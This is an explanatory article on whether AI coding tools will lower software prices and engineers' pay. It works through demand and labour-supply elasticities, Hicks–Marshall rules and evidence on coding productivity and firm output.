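# AI coding tools, the cost of software and engineers' wages

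## How software is paid for and what the wage argument claims

AI coding tools are programs, built on large language models, that write, explain and repair code. They reduce the hours people spend on a piece of software, which affects a large and well-paid occupation. About 1.7 million people worked as software developers in the United States in 2024, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. The median developer earned $133,080 a year, compared with $49,500 across all occupations.

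One argument holds that these salaries will fall. It has four steps:

1. AI lowers the cost of producing software.
2. Sellers of software compete, so the lower cost turns into a lower price.
3. Buyers take more software at the lower price, but not enough more to keep their total spending up.
4. The industry takes in less money and pays its engineers less.

Suppose a program sells for $100 a year and 1,000 firms buy it. If the price drops to $50 and 1,500 firms buy it, more software is in use, but the seller's annual revenue falls from $100,000 to $75,000. If 2,500 firms buy it at the lower price, revenue rises to $125,000 and the argument fails, because spending has gone up. Which of these happens is an empirical question.

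### Two versions of the argument

Harvey (2026) gives the version of the argument most directly about pay in *AI May Not Take Your Job — But It Might Take Your Salary*, an article on the technology news site eWeek. Harvey expects more jobs at lower pay. In Harvey's account, AI makes software so much cheaper that demand for it surges, and employers advertise more jobs. But each unit of software needs fewer people, and because AI does much of the work, employers can offer each engineer a lower salary. Harvey compares this with remote work, which forced contractors to compete on price with a worldwide workforce.

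The article gives figures for job postings, hiring and productivity, but none for engineers' pay. Its mechanism also differs from the four steps above. In Harvey's account, pay falls because each engineer competes with a larger pool of workers. The industry's revenue may well rise if demand explodes, but pay could fall even if revenue doubled.

Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist and former Facebook executive, made the forecast of falling revenue in December 2024 on All-In, a podcast he co-hosts, in the episode *DOGE kills its first bill, Zuck vs OpenAI, Google’s AI comeback*. He put the world's yearly spending on software and related things at about $5 trillion, growing by 13 percent a year, and was "pretty sure" that this market would shrink tenfold, to $500 billion. The $5 trillion figure is loose, because he attributed $1.5 trillion to software licences and another $1.5 trillion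 to IT staff inside companies but didn't describe the other $2 trillion.

He argues that Microsoft can charge what it does for Excel because a rival would have to spend heavily on engineers to build a substitute good enough that people switch, as Google did with Sheets. If a "legion of bots" can build the substitute cheaply, in his account, a rival charges $50 against Excel's $100 and accepts a thinner margin.

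Palihapitiya was talking about spending, but his figures also imply a large fall in IT staff's combined pay. The $5 trillion includes the $1.5 trillion that companies spend on their IT staff. If the total fell to $500 billion and those staff received all of it, their combined pay would still drop by two thirds. He did not draw that conclusion in the episode, though in an earlier one, according to TubeGraph's summary, he expected layoffs at large software companies.

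Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, rejected the forecast as the guest on the December episode. He pointed out that Zoho already sells a very cheap suite of business software, yet customers of more expensive products have mostly not switched. He added that most companies do not want to build and maintain their own systems. He also expected AI to let software companies compete for money that customers now spend on human services, so a vendor whose security product fell in price from $50,000 to $25,000 could make up the difference by selling agents.

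Palihapitiya agreed with that last point, which is a large concession. He restricted his forecast to "traditional" software and acknowledged that people might spend money on other things "wrapped in AI". Engineers will build those things too, so their pay depends on spending on both, but his forecast covers only traditional software.

Both men's arguments matched their business interests. Levie's company sells software subscriptions. Palihapitiya runs 8090, which uses AI to build custom software for large companies. Visser (2026), in *Why Buying “Cheap” Software Is the New AI Bubble Trade*, says the company's name refers to 80 percent of the features at a 90 percent discount. If that discount applied to the whole $5 trillion and nobody bought anything extra, the result would be exactly $500 billion. A deeper price cut with some extra buying would give the same total, but the simplest reading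 of the forecast is that it extends 8090's sales pitch to the entire market.

In *Why we raised our Series A*, Palihapitiya (June 2026) announced that 8090 had raised $135 million. Salesforce led the round. It is a leading seller of customer-management software, a category he had called "totally screwed" on the podcast. The first planned use of the money was hiring more people.

*DOGE kills its first bill, Zuck vs OpenAI, Google's AI comeback*, an All-In Predictions page that grades the hosts' predictions, points out that the forecast also has no deadline. Continued growth in software spending therefore cannot refute it.

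Investors have nonetheless taken the idea seriously. Fortune (2026) described a $1 trillion market shock that February, over fears that AI was displacing the software industry. A month earlier, Visser had argued that companies bought a subscription for every small need because building software was slow, expensive and risky. Once agents can build software at almost no cost, Visser argues, companies will stop buying many of those subscriptions, so sellers will lose volume as well as price. This argument is still about sellers' revenue and value, and share prices are weak evidence about pay. A software company's expected profits can fall because its rivals are hiring engineers to copy its product.

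### Assistants and agents

How much labour AI saves depends on the kind of tool. A coding assistant suggests or explains code while a person writes it. The engineer accepts, edits or rejects each suggestion, so the assistant mostly saves time spent typing and looking things up. A coding agent carries out a whole programming task over many steps with little supervision. To fix a fault, it reads the relevant files, changes the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The engineer's work shifts towards describing the task and checking the result.

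By late 2026, agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled engineer a day or more. They also work on old systems that few people understand. In *What Is a Software Factory?*, Palihapitiya (2026) says that 8090 used its AI system to turn a client's billing software into more than 100,000 rules in plain English in 40 days. The software had 18 million lines of code in the older languages COBOL and Assembly.

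Firms pay for AI use, including agents, by the amount of text the model reads and writes. This token spending can grow quickly. Gairola (2026), in *Chamath Palihapitiya Says AI Costs At Startup 8090 Could Hit $10 Million*, reported in March that 8090's AI costs had more than tripled since the previous November. Part of what an employer saves on engineers' time therefore goes to AI and cloud companies.

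Writing code is only part of the job. In the same essay on software factories, Palihapitiya states that new code "was never the bottleneck" in software for large organisations, and that coding agents leave all the checking, and the responsibility, to the customer's engineers. On the podcast he had put the visible front end of a business system at 3 or 4 percent of the work. The rest went into connecting it to other systems, controlling access and keeping it secure. These remarks are hard to reconcile with a tenfold fall in spending. If the code is a small part of the cost, making it free does not make the product cheap, so the forecast holds only if AI also takes over most of the remaining work.

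### Three kinds of employer

Engineers' salaries come from three sources, and cheaper coding affects each in a different way. The US government's economic statistics use nearly the same division. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Recognition of Business and Government Expenditures for Software as Investment* divides software into prepackaged (standard products for many customers), custom (made to one client's specifications) and own-account (made by an organisation for its own use). The table matches these categories to employers and lists that document's long-run price estimates beside 2023 spending figures from the Bureau's *Table 5.6.5. Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products by Type*.

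| Employer | Type of software | US private investment, 2023 | Average yearly price change to 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-services firm | Custom | $249.9 billion | +0.4% (from 1959) |
| Product company | Prepackaged | $302.8 billion | −10.1% (from 1962) |
| In-house team | Own-account | $93.0 billion | +4.1% (from 1959) |

A software-services firm builds and maintains software for clients, who have traditionally paid an hourly rate. The firm pays its engineers' salaries out of that income. If a job that took 1,000 hours now takes 600, the invoice shrinks by 40 percent unless the firm raises its rate, changes how it charges or sells the client more work. This can happen without a new competitor, as long as the client knows that the work has become quicker. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that computer systems design and related services, the industry closest to this description,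 employed 30 percent of American software developers in 2024.

A product company writes software once and sells access to many customers. Serving one more customer takes little extra engineering, so the price depends on what customers will pay and what rivals charge, and hardly at all on the hours spent building the product. When coding gets cheaper, the company keeps charging the same price and earns more profit or builds more features, until a competitor forces the price down.

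That can take a long time. On the podcast, Levie said that the price of the storage Box buys had fallen by a factor of hundreds since the company began. Customers have benefited, because Box now gives them unlimited storage, but Box still keeps 82 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct costs of the service. Software publishers employed only 9 percent of developers in 2024 and paid them the most, a median of $149,990 compared with $129,890 in computer systems design.

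In-house teams write software that their employers, such as banks, retailers and manufacturers, use themselves. The employer pays the team's salaries from sales of loans, groceries or cars, and gets the whole benefit of cheaper coding at once. A manager can keep the team and work through the backlog of requests, or cut the team and keep the workload the same. The steps about price and buyers do not literally apply here, because there is no software revenue to lose. The outcome for engineers depends on how much useful work was waiting for their time.

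Finance and insurance employed 10 percent of developers and manufacturing 8 percent, and well over a third worked outside the five largest employing industries. Industries match the three kinds of employer only roughly, but in-house work is clearly a larger part of the occupation than the $93 billion in the table suggests. That figure leaves out maintenance of existing software, which takes up much of an in-house team's time.

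Software revenue can grow even as prices fall. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the price of prepackaged software fell by about 10 percent a year from 1962 to 1998, while spending on it grew by 29 percent a year. By 2024, spending had reached $334.6 billion. Lower prices did not necessarily cause this growth. Businesses were buying personal computers in those decades and needed programs to run on them, and the bureau attributes the falling prices to sellers spreading their costs over many more copies. This history also does not show whether AI will bring in new buyers on that scale.

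### Quantity, revenue, headcount and pay

People arguing about AI and software jobs often confuse four outcomes: how much software people use, how much revenue its sellers earn, how many engineers have jobs, and how much each engineer earns. Any of these can rise while another falls. In the example of the $100 program, quantity rose by half and revenue fell by a quarter. Revenue can also hold steady while employment falls, if companies spend the money on AI or keep it as profit.

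Headcount and pay can also change independently. The wage bill is the number of engineers multiplied by their average pay. For American software developers it is roughly $225 billion a year, using the median salary in place of the average. If it fell by 20 percent, employers might have a fifth fewer engineers on unchanged salaries, or the same number earning a fifth less. They might also have 10 percent more engineers, each earning about 27 percent less, which is the kind of future Harvey describes. In that case, a survey of job postings would look encouraging even though pay had fallen.

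So a forecast about one outcome does not settle the others. Palihapitiya's forecast is about revenue, whereas the programmer Simon Willison wrote about demand for engineers in a hopeful early note, *Jevons paradox* (2024). He suggested that cheaper code could increase demand for custom software so much that companies would want more engineers than before.

### The Jevons effect

The idea behind Willison's title is the Jevons effect, a rise in the total use of a resource after people learn to use it more efficiently. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons addressed the fear that Britain would run out of coal. He thought it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect lower consumption from steam engines that burned less coal for the same work. The passage appears in *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014).

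More efficient engines made steam power cheaper, and new users adopted it. In *The Coal Question*, Jevons gave the example of mills that switched from water to steam as the engine improved. By 1856 steam supplied 137,711 horsepower in the United Kingdom's textile factories and water only 23,724. Britain's coal consumption kept rising, though John Maynard Keynes later judged Jevons's argument about it "over-strained and exaggerated".

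In the software version of the argument, engineers' labour corresponds to coal and finished software to steam power. The writer Cal Newport gives the example of a programmer who can now do the work of five. If buyers want the same amount of software as before, employers need only a fifth of their programmers. If buyers want more than five times as much, employers need more programmers than before, which would be a Jevons effect.

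Even then, engineers' pay could rise, fall or stay the same. Jevons was concerned with how much coal the country burned, but the price of a ton also depends on how hard it is to mine more. Newport notes that new mining techniques averted the coal shortage. Engineers' pay similarly depends on how many people can do the work. If demand for engineers grows and few people qualify, employers have to bid against one another and pay rises. If AI lets more people do the job, as Harvey expects, employers can fill the extra posts at the old salary or a lower one.

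## The arithmetic of price, revenue and wages

When software gets cheaper, the number of engineers who keep their jobs depends on how strongly buyers respond to the price. Economists measure that response with the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 1 percent price cut raises the quantity bought by 0.5 percent, and buyers spend less in total. If it is 1.5, the quantity rises by 1.5 percent and buyers spend more. If it is 1, total spending stays the same.

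Suppose 100 engineers each earn $200,000 a year and together produce 100 units of software a year. Their salaries are the industry's only cost, so a unit costs $200,000 to produce. Competition keeps the price equal to that cost, so the industry takes in $20 million a year, all of which goes to the engineers. Then AI doubles each engineer's output. If salaries stay the same, a unit now costs $100,000 to produce, and the price falls to $100,000 too.

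### When firms adjust headcount and when they adjust pay

With an elasticity of 0.5, halving the price multiplies sales by 2 to the power of 0.5, or about 1.41. Customers buy 141 units and spend $14.1 million. Each engineer now makes two units, so 71 engineers are enough and 29 lose their jobs. With an elasticity of 1, sales double along with output per engineer, so all 100 engineers stay. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 283 units and spend $28.3 million, and the work requires 141 engineers.

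The example so far assumes that firms can hire or dismiss as many engineers as they like at $200,000. Suppose instead that all 100 engineers stay in the industry and pay adjusts until firms want to employ them all. They now make 200 units, and the price has to fall far enough for buyers to take them all. At an elasticity of 0.5, buyers double their purchases only when the price drops to a quarter of its old level, $50,000. Revenue falls to $10 million and pay halves to $100,000, even though each engineer produces twice as much as before. At an elasticity of 1.5, the price only has to fall to about $126,000. Revenue rises to $25.2 million and pay to $252,000.

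Real labour markets lie between these extremes. When pay falls, some engineers move to other work and fewer students train for the job, which limits the fall. The labour supply elasticity measures this response as the percentage rise in the number of people willing to work as engineers when pay rises by one percent. Khanna and Morales (2024), in *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream*, estimated it for computer scientists from the growth of the American and Indian software industries between 1995 and 2010. For the United States they found 3.25 in the short run and 4.15 in the long run, once students have had time to choose different degrees.

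| Price elasticity of demand | Pay stays at $200,000 | Headcount stays at 100 | Both adjust (labour supply elasticity 3.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 engineers, revenue $14.1 million | Pay $100,000, revenue $10.0 million | 74 engineers, pay $182,000, revenue $13.5 million |
| 1 | 100 engineers, revenue $20.0 million | Pay $200,000, revenue $20.0 million | 100 engineers, pay $200,000, revenue $20.0 million |
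| 1.5 | 141 engineers, revenue $28.3 million | Pay $252,000, revenue $25.2 million | 127 engineers, pay $215,000, revenue $27.3 million |

At a supply elasticity like that of the United States, jobs adjust more than pay. Even with inelastic demand, pay falls by about 9 percent, while a quarter of the jobs disappear. In India, where Khanna and Morales estimated a supply elasticity between about 1.2 and 1.4, the same shock would cut pay by up to 18 percent.

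There are two reasons to expect pay to fall further than the table shows, at least at first. Each period in Khanna and Morales's model lasts five years, so even their short-run figure allows a good deal of time for people to move. They also estimated it from a boom, when people were entering the occupation. An engineer with 20 years' experience may be much slower to leave than a student was to join.

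### The Hicks–Marshall rules

The example treats engineers as the only cost. Software firms also pay for computing, testing, managers and sales staff, and they can change the mix. Economists handle this with the Hicks–Marshall rules, named after the British economists John Hicks and Alfred Marshall. The rules connect demand for a type of worker with demand for what the worker helps to make. *Labor Demand* (Angrist, 2024), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the rules for a competitive industry in which doubling every input doubles output and new firms enter until the price equals cost.

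Applying them to AI takes seven quantities:

- *a* is the percentage rise in output per engineer, counted in finished work. If code takes half the time to write but just as long to review and test, *a* is well below 100.
- *s* is engineers' share of total cost.
- *ε* is the price elasticity of demand for software.
- *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace engineers with other inputs when relative costs change.
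- *η* is the labour supply elasticity.
- *e* is new entry, the percentage growth in the pool of people able and willing to do the job at the current salary.
- *D* equals *sε* + (1 − *s*)*σ*. It is the percentage rise in the amount of engineering work firms buy when that work gets 1 percent cheaper.

*D* is the sum of a scale effect, *sε*, and a substitution effect, (1 − *s*)*σ*. Cheaper engineering lowers the price of software, so buyers want more software and firms need more engineering work to produce it. This is the scale effect. Firms also shift work from other inputs to engineers, which is the substitution effect.

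Now let each engineer get 10 percent more done for the same salary. For an employer, this is much like a 10 percent cut in the price of engineering work. Firms respond by buying 10 × *D* percent more of it. But each engineer also supplies 10 percent more, so the number of engineers changes by the difference:

change in headcount at unchanged pay = (*D* − 1)*a*

If *D* is above 1, firms want more engineers than before and have to compete for them. If it is below 1, there are too many engineers at the old salary. Pay then moves until the number of jobs matches the number of people who want them:

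change in pay = [(*D* − 1)*a* − *e*] / (*η* + *D*)

The numerator is the gap between the extra jobs and the extra candidates at the old salary. The denominator is how much each 1 percent rise in pay narrows that gap, because *η* percent more people want the work and firms want *D* percent fewer engineers. In the example of the 100 engineers, *s* is 1, so *D* equals *ε*, and a demand elasticity of 1 separates rises from falls in both jobs and pay.

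Once other costs come in, elastic demand is no longer enough to raise demand for engineers. Suppose engineers account for 70 percent of cost, demand is somewhat elastic at 1.2, and substitution is difficult, with *σ* at 0.4. Then *D* = 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.96, just below 1. A 10 percent rise in output per engineer cuts the price of software by 7 percent, because engineers are 70 percent of the cost. Buyers take 8.4 percent more and revenue rises by 1.4 percent, but headcount falls by 0.4 percent. The additional money goes to the other inputs, on which firms spend 5.6 percent more, because more software needs more servers, security checks and support staff, and engineers cannot easily replace them. With these values of *s* and *σ*, firms want more engineers only if the elasticity of demand is above about 1.26.

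Firms can hire more engineers even when demand is inelastic. If *ε* is 0.9 and *σ* is 1.5, *D* comes to 1.08. Revenue falls slightly, but firms hire more engineers because they have become a good replacement for something else the firms were buying. A company might have its own staff write a tool that it used to license, for example. The result therefore depends heavily on *σ*, and 0.4 is only an illustration. Khanna and Morales set the elasticity of substitution between computer scientists and other graduates at 2, which would push *D* well above 1 if other graduates were the main alternative.

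*Labor Demand Elasticities*, a textbook chapter, gives four conditions that make *D* large. Employment responds more strongly to the cost of a group of workers when demand for the product is elastic, when employers can easily substitute other inputs, when buying more of those inputs doesn't raise their price much, and when the group makes up a large share of total cost. But if employers can replace the workers more easily than customers can replace the product, a larger cost share makes employment respond less.

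The chapter also collects estimates for workers in general. An average over 32 studies puts the substitution effect at 0.45, and a study of British manufacturers puts the short-run scale effect at 0.53. They add up to about 1, close to a direct estimate of 0.93 for British plants. Estimates for British coal mines between 1950 and 1980 run from 1.0 to 1.4. None of these estimates is for software, but they suggest that an ordinary industry is near the dividing line, where higher productivity has little effect on jobs or pay. Anyone forecasting a large effect therefore needs a reason to think software is unusual.

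*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) describes the same opposing forces inside firms that adopt coding assistants. Higher software production raises the demand for labour, while productivity gains on existing tasks reduce it. The paper also describes the reallocation of tasks between junior and senior roles, which the formulas omit because they treat all engineers as alike.

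### What new entrants do to pay

The entry term *e* represents Harvey's version of the wage argument, in which AI lets more people do the job. Suppose output per engineer rises by 10 percent in an industry where *s* is 0.7, *ε* is 1.5 and *σ* is 0.5, so that *D* is 1.2. With no new entrants and a labour supply elasticity of 3.25, pay rises by about 0.4 percent. If AI also enlarges the pool of capable people by 5 percent, pay instead falls by about 0.7 percent, although headcount grows by 2.8 percent and the industry's revenue by 3.7 percent.

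Automation can also reduce the number of people who qualify for a job, which makes *e* negative in the formula. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) cites a finding by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that wages fall when a machine takes over the expert tasks in a job, because more people can do what is left. If the machine takes over the simple tasks instead, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify and wages rise. Coding agents can now do both routine repairs and work that used to need a specialist, so it is not obvious which case applies to them.

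These formulas are for small changes. Chirinko and Mallick (2011), in *The elasticity of derived demand, factor substitution, and product demand*, criticise Hicks's original formula for treating each input's share of cost as constant, when the shares move as firms substitute one input for another. Large percentages also compound, so for the doubling of output in the original example, with an elasticity of 1.5 and pay unchanged, the small-change formula gives 50 percent more engineers, while the exact answer is 41 percent. A tenfold fall in price, like the discount Palihapitiya's company is named after, is far too large for the formula to be reliable. The elasticity may also change as the price falls, since later cuts would have to attract different buyers from the first.

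### AI as a rival to engineers

So far this section has treated AI as something that makes each engineer more productive, which describes a coding assistant reasonably well. A coding agent can take over whole tasks, so it makes more sense to treat it as a separate input that competes with engineers and keeps getting cheaper.

Suppose firms use only engineers and AI, with AI making up the remaining share of cost, 1 − *s*, and the price of AI falls by *r* percent. Angrist's notes give the effect of one input's price on the demand for another, and here it comes to:

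change in headcount at unchanged pay = (1 − *s*)(*ε* − *σ*)*r*

Cheaper AI makes software cheaper, so buyers want more of it and firms need more engineers and other inputs. This effect is stronger when *ε*, the elasticity of demand for software, is higher. Cheaper AI also leads firms to replace engineers with AI, and this effect is stronger when *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is higher. Employment rises only if *ε* is larger than *σ*, so elastic demand alone is not enough. If *ε* is 1.5 and *σ* is 2, revenue grows but engineers lose jobs.

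Steele and Cruz illustrate *σ* with an office that produces 10 reports from 10 units of software and 10 units of analysts' time. If the software becomes twice as effective, output rises to 13.3 reports when the two inputs are hard to substitute for each other (*σ* = 0.5) and to 14.8 when they are easy to substitute (*σ* = 5). The difference is much larger if the office still wants only 10 reports. By the same equations, it would then need 6.7 units of analysts' time when substitution is hard and 1.8 when it is easy. Steele and Cruz conclude that a Jevons effect on jobs requires both price-sensitive buyers and technology that does not easily replace people.

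Nobody has a good estimate of *σ* between engineers and coding agents. The closest attempt is for AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates *σ* between computing and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. The simplest model gives a *σ* of 2.58. A second model, which allows for experiments getting bigger as AI models do, gives a figure indistinguishable from zero.

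If engineers are 70 percent of cost and demand elasticity is 1.2, a 10 percent fall in the price of AI reduces headcount by about 4 percent under the first estimate and raises it by 3.6 percent under the second. The data are too limited to show which estimate is right, since there are only 27 observations and the estimates rely on an assumption that research used a fixed fraction of each company's computing. More importantly, the computing in the data was used to run experiments, not to do the researchers' work for them as a coding agent does for an engineer, so even a precise estimate would not apply directly to engineers.

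AI's share of a firm's costs also matters more over time. When that share is 5 percent, a fall in the price of AI hardly affects headcount, whatever *ε* and *σ* are. When it is 50 percent, the same fall has ten times the effect. Stable employment while AI bills are small is therefore weak evidence about what happens once they are large.

### A simple rule and a simulation that breaks it

Much of the public discussion covers only the demand side. In the essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas and Shukla imagine a calculator maker whose workers become ten times as productive, and reason about it much as Newport does about programmers. Their rule is that an elasticity above 1 leads to more hiring and an elasticity below 1 to displacement. They also point out that wages can rise in a sector that is laying people off, because the remaining workers produce more.

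The rule is correct for their firm, where labour is the only cost, the price falls as far as the cost does, and calculators can't be made without workers. These are the conditions of the 100-engineer example, where *D* equals *ε*. Imas and Shukla discuss automation of whole tasks elsewhere in the essay, using a model in which a job's tasks depend on one another, but the hiring rule does not account for a machine that could do the job instead of a worker.

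Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market with a search-and-matching model, in which workers and vacancies take time to find each other. The model has 300 people and 25 firms, and each firm starts with eight positions. AI systems then enter the market as job applicants that cost 70 percent of a human wage. A person submits about one application per period, while each AI system applies to five firms. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant, add positions when extra sales justify them, and dismiss a person when replacing them with an AI system would save more over 12 periods than the cost of firing.

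At a demand elasticity of 1.5, where the simple rule predicts more hiring, 21.6 fewer people have jobs than in the same market without AI, and unemployment is 7.2 percentage points higher. The drop in employment is 12.2 people at an elasticity of 2, about two at 4 and less than one at 8.

At an elasticity of 1.5, the firms grow from 245 positions to 291, as the rule implies. But AI takes 36 percent of the employment, which is more than the growth added. In Hicks–Marshall terms, *σ* is high because an AI worker in this model can fill the same position as a person, and an elasticity of 1.5 is far below it.

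In Fofanah's model, at an elasticity of 2, AI displaces more people when it costs as much as a person than when it is 30 percent cheaper (27.7 against 12.2). Whatever its price, AI wins many openings by applying to more of them. A low price gives firms more reason to replace existing staff, but it also makes them expand, and the expansion has the larger effect. When Fofanah froze the number of positions, unemployment rose by 23.7 points, compared with 4.1 when firms could grow.

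These numbers are not forecasts for software, and Fofanah says they are not forecasts for real markets in general. The simulation also uses the elasticity of demand for a single firm's product. As the textbook chapter explains with carpet makers, customers switch between rival firms much more readily than they give up the product, so demand is usually more elastic for a firm than for its industry. An elasticity of 1.5 would be low for one firm and possibly high for the software industry. Wages in the model are fixed. If they could fall, firms would presumably keep more people and pay them less, as in the case where all 100 engineers stay.

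### When revenue and pay move apart

The argument that falling software revenue will lower engineers' pay holds only if the two are closely linked, and in several common situations they are not.

Revenue can fall while pay holds up, if enough people leave. In the original example with an elasticity of 0.5, revenue drops by 29 percent at a constant salary of $200,000, because 29 engineers have left. Pay stays constant only if engineers would move to other work rather than accept even a small pay cut. With the long-run American supply elasticity of 4.15, revenue falls by 32 percent and pay by only 7 percent. The workforce can shrink this much over a decade without dismissals, through retirements and smaller computer science classes. The people who leave may well be worse off, but their new salaries don't count in the average for engineers.

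Pay can also fall while revenue stays the same, if part of the revenue goes to AI tokens. Suppose buyers keep spending $20 million and $4 million of that goes to tokens. If all 100 engineers stay, they share the remaining $16 million and earn $160,000 each.

Owners can also take a larger share if competition is weak. In the earlier example, where output doubles and the demand elasticity is 1.5, sellers might pass on only half of the fall in unit cost, so that the price drops to $150,000 instead of $100,000. Buyers would then take 154 units, and revenue would rise to $23.1 million. At the old salary, firms would need 77 engineers, and owners would keep a new surplus of $7.7 million. If all 100 engineers stayed and owners kept the same third of revenue, revenue would rise to $25.2 million and pay would fall to about $168,000. Under full competition, with the same technology and demand, pay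 would have risen to $252,000.

Weak competition is also a reason to doubt the forecast of falling revenue. Angrist's notes show that a company with no rivals never sets a price at which demand is inelastic, because it could raise the price, sell a little less and take in more money. Revenue therefore collapses only where rivals force prices down.

Workers' pay can rise even when their share of revenue falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models a whole economy in which AI capital expands. Labour's share of income falls if *σ* is above 1, but the wage falls only if *σ* is above roughly 3. Between those values, total income grows enough to leave workers better paid despite their smaller share. The wage condition has the same form as the earlier comparison of *ε* with *σ*, with 3 in place of *ε*. The threshold may be much lower in a single industry. If demand for software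 has an elasticity of 1.5, a *σ* of 2 would lower engineers' pay, even though it would raise the average wage in that model.

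## How far faster coding lowers the cost of finished software

The Hicks–Marshall formulas start from *a*, the percentage rise in finished work per engineer. Most published figures on AI tools are narrower measures, such as how quickly a programmer completes an exercise or how much code a team writes. Coding speed has risen far more than finished work per engineer, so the cost of software has fallen much less than the coding figures suggest.

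### From request to release

Suppose a bank wants its app to let customers freeze a lost card. Product managers and engineers first decide how the feature should behave and which of the bank's systems it must connect to. An engineer writes the code, saving it in small steps called commits, and submits the complete change as a pull request. A colleague reads the pull request, asks for corrections and approves it. The team then tests the feature with the rest of the app and releases it to customers. For years afterwards, someone has to fix its bugs and adapt it when the systems around it change.

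*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026), a review of 67 sources on AI-assisted development, puts writing and testing code at about 25 to 35 percent of the work. The table uses 30 percent for a hypothetical feature that costs $100,000, and its split of the other 70 percent is only an illustration.

| Stage | Before AI | Writing and testing twice as fast | Writing and testing free | Twice as fast, but 50% more review |
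|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding and designing | $35,000 | $35,000 | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Writing and testing | $30,000 | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 |
| Reviewing | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $22,500 |
| Releasing and early maintenance | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $85,000 | $70,000 | $92,500 |

Doubling the speed of writing and testing code saves 15 percent of the total cost, and making them free saves 30 percent. Speeding up one part of a process can never save more than that part took, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If code written faster needs 50 percent more reviewing, half of the 15 percent saving is lost.

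### Why estimates of coding speed differ

Published estimates of AI's effect on coding range from a slowdown to nearly three times as much activity. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) summarises two well-known early results. In a 2023 experiment by Peng and colleagues, programmers with GitHub Copilot, which at the time completed code as they typed, finished their task 56 percent faster. In field experiments by Cui and colleagues, developers with AI produced 26 percent more, with larger gains for those newer to the job.

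METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, got the opposite result in 2025. Farrag recounts that the 16 experienced open-source developers in its trial were 19 percent slower with AI, although they had forecast a 24 percent speed-up. Afterwards, they still thought AI had made them 20 percent faster, according to the blog post *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. Surveys that ask engineers how much time they save are therefore poor evidence about cost.

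The type of code explains part of the disagreement. METR's developers worked on mature projects, where a change has to fit a lot of existing code and checking the AI's suggestion can take longer than writing the change by hand. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company that told its developers to double their output, similarly found that the gain was concentrated in newer codebases and barely present in old ones. This matters especially for in-house teams, because banks and manufacturers run a lot of old software.

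The same company's experience suggests that short experiments also miss the effect of practice. Developers completed about 12 percent more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew with use, reaching 50 percent ten months after the company set its target. The gain did not clearly increase after any of three releases of leading AI models, so practice probably mattered more than having the newest model.

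Most of the early experiments also tested assistants, which do much less than agents. Repeating them with current tools is difficult because participants must do some of their work without AI. If developers hold back the tasks for which they most want AI, the measured gain is too low. METR (2026) described such selection problems in its later experiments and considered shorter, more intensive ones with higher pay.

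Most of the 2026 evidence on agents is therefore observational, drawn from records of what developers did before and after they started using the tools.

### From more code to more software

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) is the most detailed study of what happens inside companies. It uses data from Jellyfish, whose software lets companies track their engineering teams' work. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms and about 300 million work events between January 2021 and March 2026. For each firm, the data link code changes, project tasks, calendars and staff records to the dates when the firm adopted AI tools.

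The firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare the change at a firm that had just adopted it with the change over the same months at firms that had not. This method, a staggered difference-in-differences design, works if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because the time needed for security checks, legal approval and pilot projects varies widely between firms, for reasons that have little to do with growth. The argument is reasonable, but a firm that completes its approvals quickly may also be better run in other ways.

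| Measure | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | Small, not significant | Small, not significant; a rise above 12% ruled out |

The rise in commits is the only statistically significant effect of assistants on code, while all three effects of agents are significant. These are averages for whole firms, including engineers who rarely use the tool, which is one reason they are lower than many other estimates.

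Chen and Stratton measured finished software by counting the tasks and projects that teams marked as resolved in Jira, a program for tracking work. A task counts as resolved only once its code is in use. They found no significant rise after firms adopted either kind of tool. Partial take-up cannot explain the gap between code and finished work, since both figures are averages over the same firms. To check whether teams were finishing the same number of tasks but larger ones, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. The average predicted length did not change.

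Output pass-through is the share of a gain in coding speed that shows up as more finished software. With agents, the amount of code rose 30 percent and finished software rose at most 12 percent, so pass-through was at most about 40 percent and could have been zero.

The data in that version end in March 2026, and agents have improved since then. Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November with data up to August. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the revision, which covers 655 firms and 445 million events. In the new results, lines of code rise by 44 percent and pull requests by 35.7 percent after firms adopt agents. Resolved tasks rise by 13.7 percent, though this effect is of borderline statistical significance. The output pass-through, measured against lines of code, is therefore about 31 percent.

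The finding has changed from no detectable gain in output to a probable, modest gain. Better agents are the obvious explanation, but the set of firms also changed between the two versions, which may explain some of the difference.

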